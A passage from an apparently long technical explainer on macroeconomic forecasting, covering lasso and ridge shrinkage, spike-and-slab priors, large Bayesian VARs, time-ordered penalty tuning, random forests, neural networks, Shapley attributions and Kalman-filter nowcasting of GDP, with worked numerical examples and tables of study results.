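| Inflation, lasso with 10 series | 0.59 | 0.48 | 1.14 |

Over the full period, every method cut RMSE by 21 to 27 percent relative to the benchmark. The forecasts were also similar. For production, the correlation with the ten-factor forecasts was 0.93 for ridge and 0.85 for lasso. All the gains came before 1985. After that, every method did worse than the benchmark, and factors did worst. The panel had stopped predicting these two aggregates, and changing how it was compressed did not help.

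Ten well-chosen series thus did about as well as 131. The lasso selected different series at the end of the test than at the beginning. The replacements mostly came from the same economic category, and some were sectoral or regional series that few economists would have picked by hand. This instability is what we would expect if many series were near-copies of one another. Several sets of ten series can track the same few factors, and a small change in the sample is enough to move the lasso from one set to another. The forecast hardly changes, but an explanation based on the selected series would, so the ten should not be read as the indicators that matter.

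### How many predictors belong in the model

A model is sparse if it uses a few predictors and dense if it gives small weights to many. The lasso assumes a sparse model and ridge a dense one, so neither can show which fits better. *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2021) built a model that allows for both.

Their approach is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the coefficients before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior. Ridge and the lasso fit this framework. A ridge estimate is the most probable value of β if the prior for each coefficient is a normal distribution centred on zero with variance σ²/λ, and the lasso corresponds to a prior with a sharper peak and fatter tails. Giannone and colleagues use a "spike-and-slab" prior:

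- with probability 1 − q, β[i] = 0
- with probability q, β[i] is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²γ²

The inclusion probability q sets how many predictors enter, and γ² sets how far the included coefficients can move from zero. Ridge is the case q = 1. Older selection methods had no equivalent of γ² and could limit overfitting only by dropping predictors, so their design almost guaranteed small models.

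Giannone and colleagues gave equal prior probability to every value of q, and likewise to every value of the share of variance that the predictors explain, which for N standardised predictors is

R² = qNγ²/(qNγ² + 1)

With N = 130 and R² = 0.5, a model with q = 0.05 has about 6.5 predictors and γ = 0.39. A model with q = 1 has all 130 and γ = 0.09. The larger model therefore starts with much stronger shrinkage, which makes the comparison between them fair.

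They estimated the model on six well-known data sets.

| Data set | Target | Possible predictors | Observations | Most likely q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro 1 | monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 | about 0.23 |
| Macro 2 | GDP growth of countries, 1960–1985 | 60 | 90 | near 1 |
| Finance 1 | US stock returns above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | 1, but very uncertain |
| Finance 2 | returns of individual US shares | 144 | 1.4 million | intermediate |
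| Micro 1 | murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | near 0 |
| Micro 2 | court rulings on expropriation | 138 | 312 | near 1 |

Only the murder-rate data pointed to a sparse model, with one predictor appearing in 65 percent of the posterior draws and the others appearing rarely. In the production data, which come from FRED-MD, a q of 0.23 implies about 30 predictors, but different draws used different sets and no series was consistently absent. Forcing q to be very small produced clearer patterns in all six data sets, so a researcher who assumes a sparse model will tend to find one.

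They then forecast production from 1970 to 2014, adding a year of data at a time. Averaging all the models, weighted by posterior probability, generally gave better forecasts than averaging only models with at most five or ten predictors. Choosing the single best small model was usually worse still. Many variants of the lasso, tuned in different ways, beat the full average in only a few cases across the six data sets, and only slightly. For production, though, models with about 30 predictors had a better predictive score than models that used nearly all 130. This result supports averaging many medium-sized models with shrinkage more than it supports pure ridge.

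### Replies in defence of sparse models

Domenico Giannone co-wrote both of these studies. He also co-wrote *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* with Chi and colleagues, and that paper cites the two studies to help justify a ridge penalty. Evidence from other researchers is therefore especially useful.

Sparse models can be justified in theory even when most coefficients are not exactly zero. *Inference for High-Dimensional Sparse Econometric Models* (2012) defines approximate sparsity, in which a few predictors approximate the best forecast with only a small error. If this holds, the lasso can estimate the model from limited data. The usual argument for assuming sparsity is that a model with many predictors and no other structure can't be estimated well anyway. Macroeconomic panels have common factors as another source of structure, so the argument is weaker for them than in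 a field such as genetics.

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, questioned the spike-and-slab prior. Giving a useless predictor a tiny coefficient fits the data almost as well as leaving it out, so the model may include many useless series. They replaced the normal distribution for the included coefficients with a fatter-tailed one. In the production data, only 7 of the 130 predictors then appeared in more than half of the draws, which looks like a sparse model. They also added two series of random numbers to each data set. In the production data, the model included these random series in 12 and 21 percent of draws, not far below the typical 23 percent for real series. In the cross-country growth data, it included them in more than 55 percent.

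These tests weaken the evidence that many predictors matter. An inclusion rate of one in five means little if randomly generated series can be included that often. But Fava and Lopes compared inclusion rates, not forecasts, and used one set of random series per data set. Their own version also failed to recover a known sparse model when noise was high. They agree with Giannone and colleagues that nobody should assume a sparse model without statistical evidence.

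*Testing for sparse idiosyncratic components in factor-augmented regression models* (2023) offers a more constructive reply by combining the two. It first accounts for the common factors and then tests whether any individual series adds information. It finds such information in several economic data sets. In simulations the test detects a few large coefficients well and many small ones poorly, so its rejections probably reflect a few useful series. Forecasters can apply this idea with a factor-augmented regression that puts a lasso penalty on the idiosyncratic components.

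Sparse models have also won some forecast comparisons. *Sparse structures with LASSO through Principal Components* (2019) used more than 2,000 series to forecast fixed investment. Most lasso variants beat the factor models, but mostly because the factor models did poorly from 2008 to 2014, an unusual period. The variants had similar errors even though one typically chose 55 series, others about 25 and the sparsest between 2 and 9. This confirms that a model's accuracy is weak evidence about which series, or how many, belong in it.

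In *Robust high-dimensional Bayesian regression with non-Gaussian errors under global—local shrinkage priors*, the most recent example using FRED-MD, Arashi (2026) regressed eight aggregates on 30 indicators and found only 22 clearly non-zero coefficients out of 240. This adds less than it seems to, because the indicators came from the same month as the outcomes, so the regressions were not forecasts. Arashi also compared only two sparse models with different error distributions, and included no dense model or autoregression.

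### Large Bayesian vector autoregressions

The regressions so far forecast one target at one horizon. A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts every series in the panel together. If z[t] is the list of all N series, the equation is

z[t] = c + A[1]z[t−1] + … + A[p]z[t−p] + u[t]

Each A is an N × N table of coefficients and u[t] is a list of errors. Once the tables are known, the forecaster can iterate the system to any horizon, because it forecasts all the predictors as well as the target. The forecaster can also use it to make conditional forecasts, such as how employment would develop if interest rates followed a given path.

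The drawback of a larger system is that it has many more coefficients. With 12 lags, a system of 3 series has 111 coefficients, one of 20 has 4,820 and one of 126 has 190,638. Each equation in the 126-series system has 1,513 coefficients, far more than there are months of data, so OLS can't estimate them.

Robert Litterman and colleagues developed the standard remedy in Minneapolis in the 1980s, and economists call it the Minnesota prior. It expresses the idea, in the words of *Minnesota BART* (2025), that without data the best first guess is "today's value equals yesterday's value" plus a small change. For series in levels, the prior mean is 1 for a series' own first lag and 0 for every other coefficient. For growth rates, forecasters often set the first one to 0 as well. The prior standard deviations in the equation for series i are

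- own lag k: κ/k
- lag k of series j: (κ × w/k) × (s[i]/s[j])

A smaller tightness κ means more shrinkage overall. The weight w, which is below 1, shrinks the coefficients on other series' lags more than those on a series' own lags. The ratio of residual standard deviations, s[i]/s[j], adjusts for units. With κ = 0.2, w = 0.5 and equally volatile series, the prior standard deviation is 0.2 for the own first lag, 0.05 for the own fourth lag, 0.1 for another series' first lag and 0.025 for its fourth.

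Each equation is then close to a ridge regression with a different penalty on each coefficient. The penalty is inversely proportional to the prior variance, so it is 16 times as large on the fourth lag as on the first. De Mol and colleagues note that a plain ridge regression for forecasting one month ahead is one equation of a VAR with a single lag. They suggest that these refinements would help when the model includes more lags or when a series' own past is informative.

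The prior has to be tighter in a larger system. If the ridge penalty should rise in proportion to N, the prior standard deviation should fall in proportion to 1/√N. Moving from 20 series to 126 would then reduce κ from 0.2 to about 0.08. *Large Bayesian vector auto regressions* (Marta Bańbura, Domenico Giannone and Lucrezia Reichlin, 2010) also tightens the prior as the system grows, by choosing κ so that a larger system fits a few key variables in the estimation sample no more closely than a small VAR does. Another option is to choose the κ with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under the model, averaged over the prior. This probability is a product of one-step-ahead forecast probabilities, so overfitting lowers it.

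With tightness set this way, Bańbura and her co-authors found that adding macroeconomic and sectoral series improved the forecasts of a small monetary VAR. About 20 series gave most of the gain. Gary Koop (2013) later compared several priors on 168 US series. Bayesian VARs tended to forecast better than factor methods, and the simple Minnesota prior usually did about as well as more elaborate ones.

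Gruber and Kastner (2022), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (journal version 2025), found that whether a sparse or dense prior forecast better depended on the variable and the period. *Inducing Sparsity and Shrinkage in Time-Varying Parameter Models* (2019) reports that setting small coefficients to zero often improved forecasts, most clearly in models with 20 variables, but that the sparse versions tended to do worse in recessions. A central bank that cares most about recessions would therefore have reason to keep the small coefficients.

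*Bayesian inference of sparsity in stable vector autoregressive processes* (2026) gives a different reason for setting coefficients to zero. In a system of 20 macroeconomic variables with four lags, two dense priors produced only unstable estimates, which imply forecasts that eventually grow without bound. Every draw under a comparable sparse prior was stable. Stability is an advantage at long horizons, but this comparison did not measure forecast errors, and a tighter dense prior might also produce stable estimates.

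### Choosing the penalty in time order

All of these methods depend on λ or κ, and fit inside the sample cannot guide the choice, because it always favours the smallest penalty. The forecaster needs a rehearsal of real forecasting:

1. Set a grid of penalties. Chi and colleagues used 40 values between 0.2 and 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
2. For each month in a validation period, estimate the model at every penalty on the data available by then, and forecast h months ahead.
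3. Choose the penalty with the smallest average loss over the validation period.
4. Fix that penalty and measure accuracy over a later test period, still re-estimating the coefficients each month.

Chi and colleagues used 130 series to forecast quantiles of the next month's change in the unemployment rate, validating on 1980–1999 and testing on 2000–2024. The table shows the quantile loss for the linear version of their model, relative to a forecast that ignores the panel. The first column is the variance of the fitted forecasts as a share of its maximum, so lower values mean more shrinkage.

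| Variance share | Median, validation | Median, test | 95% quantile, validation | 95% quantile, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 (no shrinkage) | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.33 | 1.28 |

Strong shrinkage turned a panel that made forecasts worse into one that improved them. The gain is only about one and a half standard errors for the median but more than two for the 95 percent quantile, which captures the risk of a sharp rise in unemployment. The validation results predicted the test results well, except that moderate shrinkage did better than expected for the upper quantile. Neural networks need a similar penalty, chosen in the same way.

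Standard software often uses random cross-validation instead, which assigns months at random to, say, ten groups and predicts each group with a model estimated on the other nine. This works for independent observations, but 12-month growth from June and 12-month growth from July share 11 months. If June is held out, there is about a 99 percent chance that the estimation sample includes at least one of May and July.

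Suppose monthly growth is pure noise and therefore unpredictable. If slow-moving predictors let a model match June to a neighbouring month and reuse that month's outcome, the error comes from only two monthly figures, one dropped and one added. The expected squared error is then 2/12 of the target's variance, which gives a relative RMSE of 0.41 even though the forecast has no skill. Weak penalties make such copying easier, so random cross-validation tends to choose too small a λ. The time-ordered procedure avoids the problem because, at each forecast date, the latest predictors usable for training are h months old. The harm is much smaller one month ahead, where successive errors have little correlation, although the model is still trained on months that come after the one it predicts.

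Even a penalty chosen by validation in time order can perform poorly after the economy changes. In De Mol and colleagues' results for industrial production, the best ridge penalty for 1971–1984 was about 141, with a relative MSE of 0.38. A forecaster who kept that penalty would have had a relative MSE of 1.08 from 1985 to 2002. A penalty eight times as heavy would have given 0.98, barely better than ignoring the panel. Rechoosing the penalty every few years on recent data lets it adapt, but only after the forecasts have deteriorated.

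## Adding non-linear machine learning

Factor models and shrinkage methods use fixed coefficients, so a one-point rise in a credit spread changes the forecast by the same amount in a boom as in a banking crisis. Non-linear methods drop this restriction. *Temporal Disaggregation of GDP* (Jung, 2025) derives the forecast error that the restriction causes. Suppose GDP growth responds to industrial production with a coefficient of 0.3 in normal quarters and 0.6 in crises, and one quarter in ten is a crisis. If production varies equally in both, OLS estimates a coefficient of about 0.33. In a crisis quarter when production falls by 5 percent, the forecast is too high by 0.27 × 5 = 1.35 percentage points. In a normal quarter when production grows by 1 percent, it is off by only 0.03 points.

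A model that learned both coefficients would remove these errors. But 130 quarters of data would contain only about 13 crisis quarters, so its estimate of the second coefficient would be very noisy.

### Regression trees

A regression tree sorts past months into groups and forecasts the average outcome of the group that the current month falls into. The figures in the table are invented, and the target is the change in unemployment over the next year.

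| Month | Credit spread (points) | Unemployment rate (%) | Change over next year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.2 | 6.0 | −0.6 |
| C | 1.5 | 8.0 | −1.0 |
| D | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| E | 2.9 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| F | 3.4 | 7.0 | 1.0 |

With no split, the forecast is the overall average, 0.3, and the squared errors add up to 5.90. The algorithm then tries every threshold on every predictor. The best threshold on unemployment, 7.5 percent, lowers the sum to 3.87. A threshold of 2.35 on the spread lowers it to 1.58, so the tree splits there. The four low-spread months average −0.3, with squared errors totaling 1.08, and the two high-spread months average 1.5, with squared errors totaling 0.50.

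It then repeats the search inside each group. Among the low-spread months, the best split is at an unemployment rate of 5.5 percent, which gives this rule:

- spread above 2.35: forecast a rise of 1.5 points
- spread below 2.35, unemployment below 5.5 percent: forecast a rise of 0.2
- spread below 2.35, unemployment above 5.5 percent: forecast a fall of 0.8

Unemployment now affects the forecast only when the spread is low. A linear regression would include this interaction only if the forecaster thought to add it. But a tree can keep splitting until every month has its own group, and it then fits the past perfectly but forecasts badly.

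### Random forests and boosting

A random forest reduces this overfitting by averaging many different trees. In the best-known application to inflation, which used 500 trees, the procedure was as follows:

1. Draw a new sample from the data at random, taking blocks of consecutive months.
2. Grow a tree on it, considering only a random third of the predictors at each split, until the groups are down to about five observations.
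3. Repeat 500 times and average the forecasts.

If each tree's error has variance σ² and any two trees have error correlation ρ, the average of B trees has error variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/B)

With ρ = 0.3 and B = 500, the variance is about 0.30σ². Adding more trees would barely reduce it, but making the trees less correlated would, which is why each split considers only some of the predictors.

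Boosting builds the trees in sequence. Each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones, and the forecaster adds only a fraction η of it:

new forecast = old forecast + η × (tree fitted to the remaining errors)

In the example, the forecast starts at the average of 0.3, and we assume that every tree splits the spread at 2.35. The high-spread months have an initial average error of 1.2, so with η = 0.05 the first step raises their forecast to 0.36. Their forecast reaches 1.07 after 20 steps and 1.49 after 100, close to the group average of 1.5. Stopping early therefore shrinks the forecast toward the overall average, and the forecaster has to choose the number of steps as carefully as a ridge penalty.

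### Why a forest cannot forecast beyond its training data

Every tree forecasts an average of past outcomes, so a forest's forecast is a weighted average of past outcomes, with no negative weights. It therefore can't fall outside the range of outcomes in the training data. A forest trained on the six months above could never forecast a rise of more than 2 points, even if the spread reached 10. Boosted trees can forecast slightly outside the range, but their forecast also stays constant beyond the outermost thresholds.

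This limit matters more when the target is the annual inflation rate than when it is the monthly price change. Dutch annual inflation peaked at 17.1 percent in September 2022 after years near 2 percent, so a forest trained on the annual rate could not have forecast that peak. A forest trained on monthly price changes is less constrained because it can forecast several large changes in a row, and twelve monthly rises of 1 percent compound to 12.7 percent.

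Another way round the limit is to let some trees have negative weights. Beck and Wolf (2025), in *Forecasting Inflation With the Hedged Random Forest*, choose weights that sum to one and minimise an estimate of the squared error that gives recent months more influence. The absolute values of the weights may sum to at most 2. If one tree forecasts 3 percent and another 5 percent, weights of −0.5 and 1.5 give 6 percent. The method consistently beat the standard forest in their tests on US and Swiss inflation from 1990 to 2023.

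### A small neural network

A neural network passes weighted sums of the predictors through a simple bent function. With one hidden layer, the equations are

hidden[j] = a(w[j]′x + b[j])

forecast = c + γ[1] × hidden[1] + … + γ[r] × hidden[r]

A common choice for a is the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by α, a number between 0 and 1. For example, a network with one hidden unit, a(spread − 2), might forecast −0.2 + 1.2 × hidden. With α = 0, it forecasts −0.2 for any spread below 2, 1.0 for a spread of 3 and 4.6 for a spread of 6. Unlike a forest, the network extrapolates, but the line it follows may be wrong. With α = 1, the bend disappears and the model is an ordinary linear regression.

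Even a small network with 130 predictors and eight hidden units has 1,057 parameters to estimate, while a sample from 1960 to 1980 has only about 240 months of data. Forecasters therefore penalise the squared weights, as in ridge regression.

### The random forest's record on US inflation

*Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, by Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2021), made random forests popular among inflation forecasters. Their 2019 working paper gives the details. They took 122 series from the January 2016 vintage of FRED-MD and added four factors. With four lags of everything, each model had 508 possible predictors. They forecast monthly consumer price inflation 1 to 12 months ahead for 1990–2015, re-estimating on rolling windows of 30 years or more, and added up the monthly forecasts to get inflation over longer periods. The table gives RMSEs relative to a random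 walk, which for the whole year is the Atkeson–Ohanian rule.

| Model | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 6 | h = 12 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.22 |
| UC-SV | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Four factors | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.17 |
| Lasso | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Ridge | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Bagged linear regressions | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
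| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Linear, with the forest's predictors | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Forest, with the lasso's predictors | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The forest had the lowest RMSE at most horizons, but much of its lead over the random walk arises because the random walk is a weak benchmark that repeats last month's noisy inflation rate. At the single-month horizons shown, the forest improves on the autoregression by 7 to 10 percent and on ridge by only 1 to 4 percent. Ridge stayed in the Model Confidence Set for squared errors at 14 of the 15 horizons, so the data could rarely distinguish its accuracy from the forest's.

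For the whole year, the forest's RMSE was 13 percent below ridge's. No model predicts month-to-month noise, so it pushes single-month RMSE ratios towards 1, but it partly averages out over a year. The p-value against UC-SV was 0.07, so some doubt remains even about this result.

The last two rows help explain the gain. Replacing the forest with linear regressions on the predictors it selected raised the whole-year ratio from 0.77 to 0.94. Keeping the forest but giving it the lasso's predictors raised the ratio only to 0.80. Non-linearity therefore appears to matter more than the choice of predictors, except one month ahead, where the linear version was best. However, the bagged regressions, which average linear models over 100 resampled data sets, reached 0.82, so averaging may account for a good part of the apparent gain from non-linearity.

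In a wider comparison that included boosted trees, regressions with interaction terms and a network with three hidden layers, the forest was best or tied for best at 11 of 15 horizons, while the network was generally the worst. Machine learning also did better than the three simple benchmarks in a real-time test on 2001–2015. The forest was most accurate for inflation accumulated over three, six and twelve months, and ridge was most accurate one month ahead.

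### Replications and the Dutch study

Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva (2024), in *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, reproduced the main US results, then added more methods, data for Canada and the UK, and US data to October 2022. In this wider test, other methods were competitive with the forest and often more accurate. According to Berben and colleagues, the forest's advantage carried over to the UK but less convincingly to Canada. Naghi and colleagues also found the forest's forecasts disappointing in 2020–2022, when a stochastic volatility model and some boosting methods did better. A forest can still do well in such a period with more detailed data. Boaretto and Medeiros (2023) used a forest with both aggregate Brazilian inflation and its components, and report remarkable accuracy at medium and long horizons from the pandemic onwards.

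The ranking was different in the Dutch study, where Berben and colleagues used 129 series and 18-year rolling windows to forecast annual inflation for 2010–2023. Ridge was the best method overall, and tree-based models did relatively poorly. Only one of them, a forest that included factors and forecast monthly price changes, consistently beat the benchmark. The short windows may have made the tree-based models less accurate, because they need many observations to find interactions. The panel also lacked long monthly series on energy and food prices, which drove most of the surge in headline inflation.

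How the forecast was constructed mattered more than whether the model was linear. Ridge regression was the best machine-learning method when it forecast monthly price changes that were then summed, and the worst when it forecast the annual rate directly. One month ahead, eleven of the twelve monthly changes that make up the annual rate are already known, and summing preserves them exactly. A direct ridge regression needs a coefficient near 1 on the current annual rate, but the penalty shrinks that coefficient towards zero, which probably explains why it performed so badly.

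Beck and Wolf found the same pattern with their forest. For US consumer prices one month ahead, the RMSE was 0.3 percentage points when they added up monthly forecasts and 0.8 when they forecast the annual rate directly. At 12 months, when none of the monthly changes is known, the RMSEs were 1.8 and 1.7, respectively. Anyone comparing a forest with a linear model should therefore define the target the same way for both.

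### Separating non-linearity from the other ingredients

Machine-learning methods differ from standard regressions in several ways at once, so comparing their forecasts can't establish which difference matters. In *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020; journal version 2022), Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues therefore started with an autoregression and a factor-augmented regression and changed one feature at a time: non-linearity, the type of shrinkage, the method of tuning, and the loss function. They forecast five monthly US series (industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices, the term spread and housing starts) 1 to 24 months ahead, over almost 40 years.

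They converted each squared error into

R² = 1 − (squared error)/(variance of the target)

and averaged the difference between models with and without the feature. Suppose the target has a variance of 4, and adding non-linearity lowers the MSE from 2.8 to 2.6. R² then rises from 0.30 to 0.35, so the effect is 0.05, equivalent to a 3.6 percent cut in RMSE.

To add non-linearity they used random forests and kernel ridge regression, which forecasts from the similarity between the current month and each past month:

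forecast = sum over past months i of weight[i] × K(x[i], x[now])

This is ordinary ridge if K is the sum of products of the predictors, but the forecast is non-linear if K falls towards zero as two months become less alike. Comparing the two versions isolates non-linearity better than comparing a forest with OLS, because a forest also averages hundreds of models.

The experiment gave these results:

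- Non-linearity improved forecasts of all five targets substantially, and most at long horizons.
- Lasso, ridge and elastic net did not improve on factors as a way to compress the panel.
- For tuning, BIC and K-fold cross-validation, which holds out one part of the sample at a time, did best on average.
- The loss function used by support vector regression, which ignores small errors, almost never helped.
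- A large panel helped, and its benefit grew with the horizon.

They recommend extracting factors first and then using them as inputs to a non-linear method. This differs from the inflation study, where the forest's inputs included all the series and the factors had almost no weight.

The cross-validation result seems to conflict with the danger of random folds when 12-month targets overlap. The danger may have been smaller here because most of the models tested used lags and a few factors, so they were less able to match a month with its neighbour and copy the neighbour's outcome. K-fold also uses the whole sample for tuning, whereas a time-ordered validation period may be short and unusual. A forecaster who uses K-fold at long horizons can reduce the danger by holding out blocks of consecutive months and dropping the months on either side of each block from the training data.

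### A neural network that added little

Chi and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Besides the linear forecasts of next month's unemployment described earlier, they tried networks with up to two hidden layers and eight units per layer. The linear model is the special case with α = 1 or no hidden layer. The table gives quantile losses for 2000–2024 relative to a forecast that ignores the panel. "Strong" shrinkage means that the variance of the fitted forecasts is 0.2 times its maximum.

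| Quantile | Linear, strong | Network, strong | Linear, none | Network, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.73 | 1.82 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| 25% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| 95% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 1.28 | 1.30 |

Averaged over the seven quantiles, removing shrinkage raises the linear model's relative loss from 0.90 to 1.31, while replacing the linear model with the network raises it only to 0.92. The network does no better than the linear model even at the 95 percent quantile, which represents the risk of a sharp rise in unemployment and is where a non-linear response to financial stress would be most plausible. The comparison is fair to the network because the procedure allowed a sharp bend (α = 0), a milder one (α = 0.5) or none (α = 1).

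### Why the studies disagree

The choice of benchmark explains little of the conflict. The quantile study measures losses against a constant forecast, which is a weak benchmark, but this choice doesn't affect the comparison between its linear and neural versions.

The forecast horizon is a better explanation. The network's published losses are for one month ahead, where non-linearity did not help in the inflation study either. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found the largest gains from non-linearity at long horizons, and the forest's clearest lead over ridge was for inflation over a year. But Chi and colleagues also forecast unemployment 12 months ahead, and their charts show nearly identical linear and non-linear forecasts. They give no losses for that horizon, so a modest difference in accuracy could be hard to see.

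The choice of target is a weaker explanation, since unemployment was among the five series for which non-linearity helped. The loss function may matter more. Squared error gives the few months with very large misses much more weight than quantile loss does, and Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that non-linearity helped most when uncertainty was high and credit was tight.

The type of non-linear model also differs. Chi and colleagues tested only neural networks, and a network was also generally the worst non-linear method for inflation. Their result is strong evidence against using small networks to forecast one month ahead, but much weaker evidence against using forests.

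Sample size also affects the result. Jung estimated monthly GDP growth from monthly indicators in China, Germany, the UK and the US, training the models on only 60 to 130 quarters. Neither boosted trees nor a neural network systematically beat linear methods in any country. With so few observations, shrinkage helped far more than flexibility. For the US, the R² of an unpenalised linear method fell from 0.72 with current indicators only to −1.07 with two lags added, while an elastic net reached 0.87 with one lag.

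A forecaster can reasonably start by tuning a linear model with shrinkage, then add a random forest for horizons of six months or more, and keep the forest only if it beats the tuned linear model on the same target definition.

### Letting the factors act non-linearly

Non-linearity can also enter through the link between factors and series. Chernis, Mumtaz and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model*, let each series respond to the factors through its own unknown curve:

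x[i,t] = g[i](f[t]) + e[i,t]

The factors themselves follow a linear VAR. For each curve the researchers use a Gaussian process, a prior under which quarters with similar factors should have similar values. With one factor, the prior correlation between the curve's values in quarters s and t is

exp(−(f[s] − f[t])²/(2ℓ²))

With ℓ = 1, the correlation is 0.995 if the factors differ by 0.1, and 0.14 if they differ by 2. A larger ℓ makes the curve smoother.

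The model used 105 series from FRED-QD to forecast the joint distribution of GDP, payrolls, consumer prices and the federal funds rate. The benchmark was a linear dynamic factor model with four factors and changing volatility. Over 1992–2023, the best non-linear version, with only two factors, cut the loss relative to the benchmark by nearly 14 percent one quarter ahead and by about 6 percent two years ahead. Ending the test before the pandemic reduced the one-quarter gain to about 9 percent.

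In the calmer years before 2008, the one-quarter gain almost vanished. The best non-linear version had a loss of 0.99 relative to the benchmark, and a linear model with two factors instead of the benchmark's four did better, at 0.96. For forecasts two years ahead, the non-linear model kept a significant gain of about 5 percent.

The gains also differed by target. One quarter ahead, the largest gain, almost 14 percent, was for the federal funds rate. Interest rates near zero have little room to fall, and a linear model can't represent that floor. The 7 percent gain for GDP was not statistically significant. For inflation, a linear model with eight factors did about as well as the non-linear approach, and payroll forecasts did not improve.

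### Using attributions to find errors

A random forest has no coefficients to inspect, so a faulty input is harder to notice than in a regression. Attribution methods help by splitting a forecast into contributions from each predictor. A predictor's Shapley value, often labelled its SHAP value in software, is the change in the expected forecast when that predictor is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the predictors one at a time.

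For month B in the tree example, the average forecast is 0.3 and the tree's forecast is −0.8. The spread contributes −0.68 and unemployment −0.42, which add up to the difference of −1.1. If someone had typed the spread as 12 instead of 1.2, the forecast would be 1.5 and the spread's contribution would rise to +1.37. A large change in a series' contribution from one month to the next is a good reason to check that series for a typing error, a changed definition or a wrong transformation code. When a linear and a non-linear model suddenly diverge, comparing each series' contribution in the two models shows which series to inspect.

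Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy falls when one predictor's values are shuffled. Averaged over many months, it can reveal leakage. If a series that is published late or heavily revised turns out to be by far the most important, the test may be using figures that nobody had at the time. Shuffling one of ten near-identical price indices changes little, because the other nine contain the same information, so it is better to shuffle related series as a group.

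Attributions are much less useful for explaining the economy. In the US inflation study, ridge and the forest made nearly equally accurate single-month forecasts, but ridge relied mainly on past inflation, other prices and employment, while the forest gave more weight to detailed prices, interest and exchange rates, employment and housing.

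## Nowcasting GDP with a dynamic factor model

In mid-May, a US forecaster has payrolls and retail sales for April, a few business surveys for May and nothing for June. The first GDP figure for the quarter will come out at the end of July. A factor-augmented regression needs a complete row of predictors, so the forecaster has to fill the gaps before using it. A dynamic factor model (DFM) describes how the factors move from month to month and how each series responds to them. These relations are enough to estimate every missing value, including GDP, and to update the estimates whenever a new figure arrives.

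### The two equations

x[t] = μ + Λf[t] + e[t]

f[t] = Af[t−1] + u[t]

The upper line, the measurement equation, is the static factor model with the series' means, μ, added. The lower line, the transition equation, is a small vector autoregression in which the table A links this month's factors to last month's and u[t] is a list of shocks. Together, the two equations form a state-space model, whose state is the list of unobserved factors.

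The simplest version assumes that the shocks and idiosyncratic components are normally distributed and that the idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated across series. Many applied versions let each idiosyncratic component depend on its own past, because a strike or a harsh winter can distort one series for several months.

Suppose there is one factor, with A = 0.9 and a shock variance of 0.19. The factor's long-run variance is then 0.19/(1 − 0.9²) = 1. Before any data arrive, the best estimate of the factor is 0, with a variance of 1.

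### One release, its news and its weight

With one factor, the Kalman filter keeps two numbers, the current estimate m and its variance P. Take a standardised series with loading λ and idiosyncratic variance r. When its new figure arrives, the filter makes these calculations:

1. The predicted figure is λ × m.
2. The news is the published figure minus the predicted one.
3. The variance of the news is S = λ² × P + r.
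4. The gain is K = λ × P/S.
5. The new estimate is m + K × news.
6. The new variance is P × (1 − K × λ).

Let m = 0, P = 1, λ = 0.8 and r = 0.36, and suppose the statistical agency publishes a value of 1.0. The prediction was 0, so the news is 1.0. The variance of the news is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so the gain is 0.8. The factor estimate rises to 0.8 and its variance falls to 1 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.36. If GDP growth has a loading of 2 on the factor, the nowcast rises by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 percentage points.

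The weight of a release is the change in the nowcast per unit of news, here 2 × K = 1.6. New data change the nowcast by the sum of each release's weight times its news, so a forecaster can trace the change to particular releases. The table treats the figure above as retail sales and adds a later figure for factory output, with the same loading and an independent idiosyncratic component.

| Release | Published | Predicted | News | Weight | Change in nowcast | Factor variance afterwards |
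|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail sales | 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.60 | +1.60 | 0.36 |
| Factory output | 0.5 | 0.64 | −0.14 | 0.98 | −0.14 | 0.22 |

Factory output was above average but lowered the nowcast because the model's forecast for it, raised by strong retail sales, was even higher. Factory output also had a smaller weight than retail sales because the factor was less uncertain by then. If both figures had come out on the same day, each would have had a weight of 0.98. The nowcast would still have risen by 1.46 points, but retail sales would have accounted for 0.98 points instead of 1.60. Each release's contribution therefore depends partly on the publication calendar.

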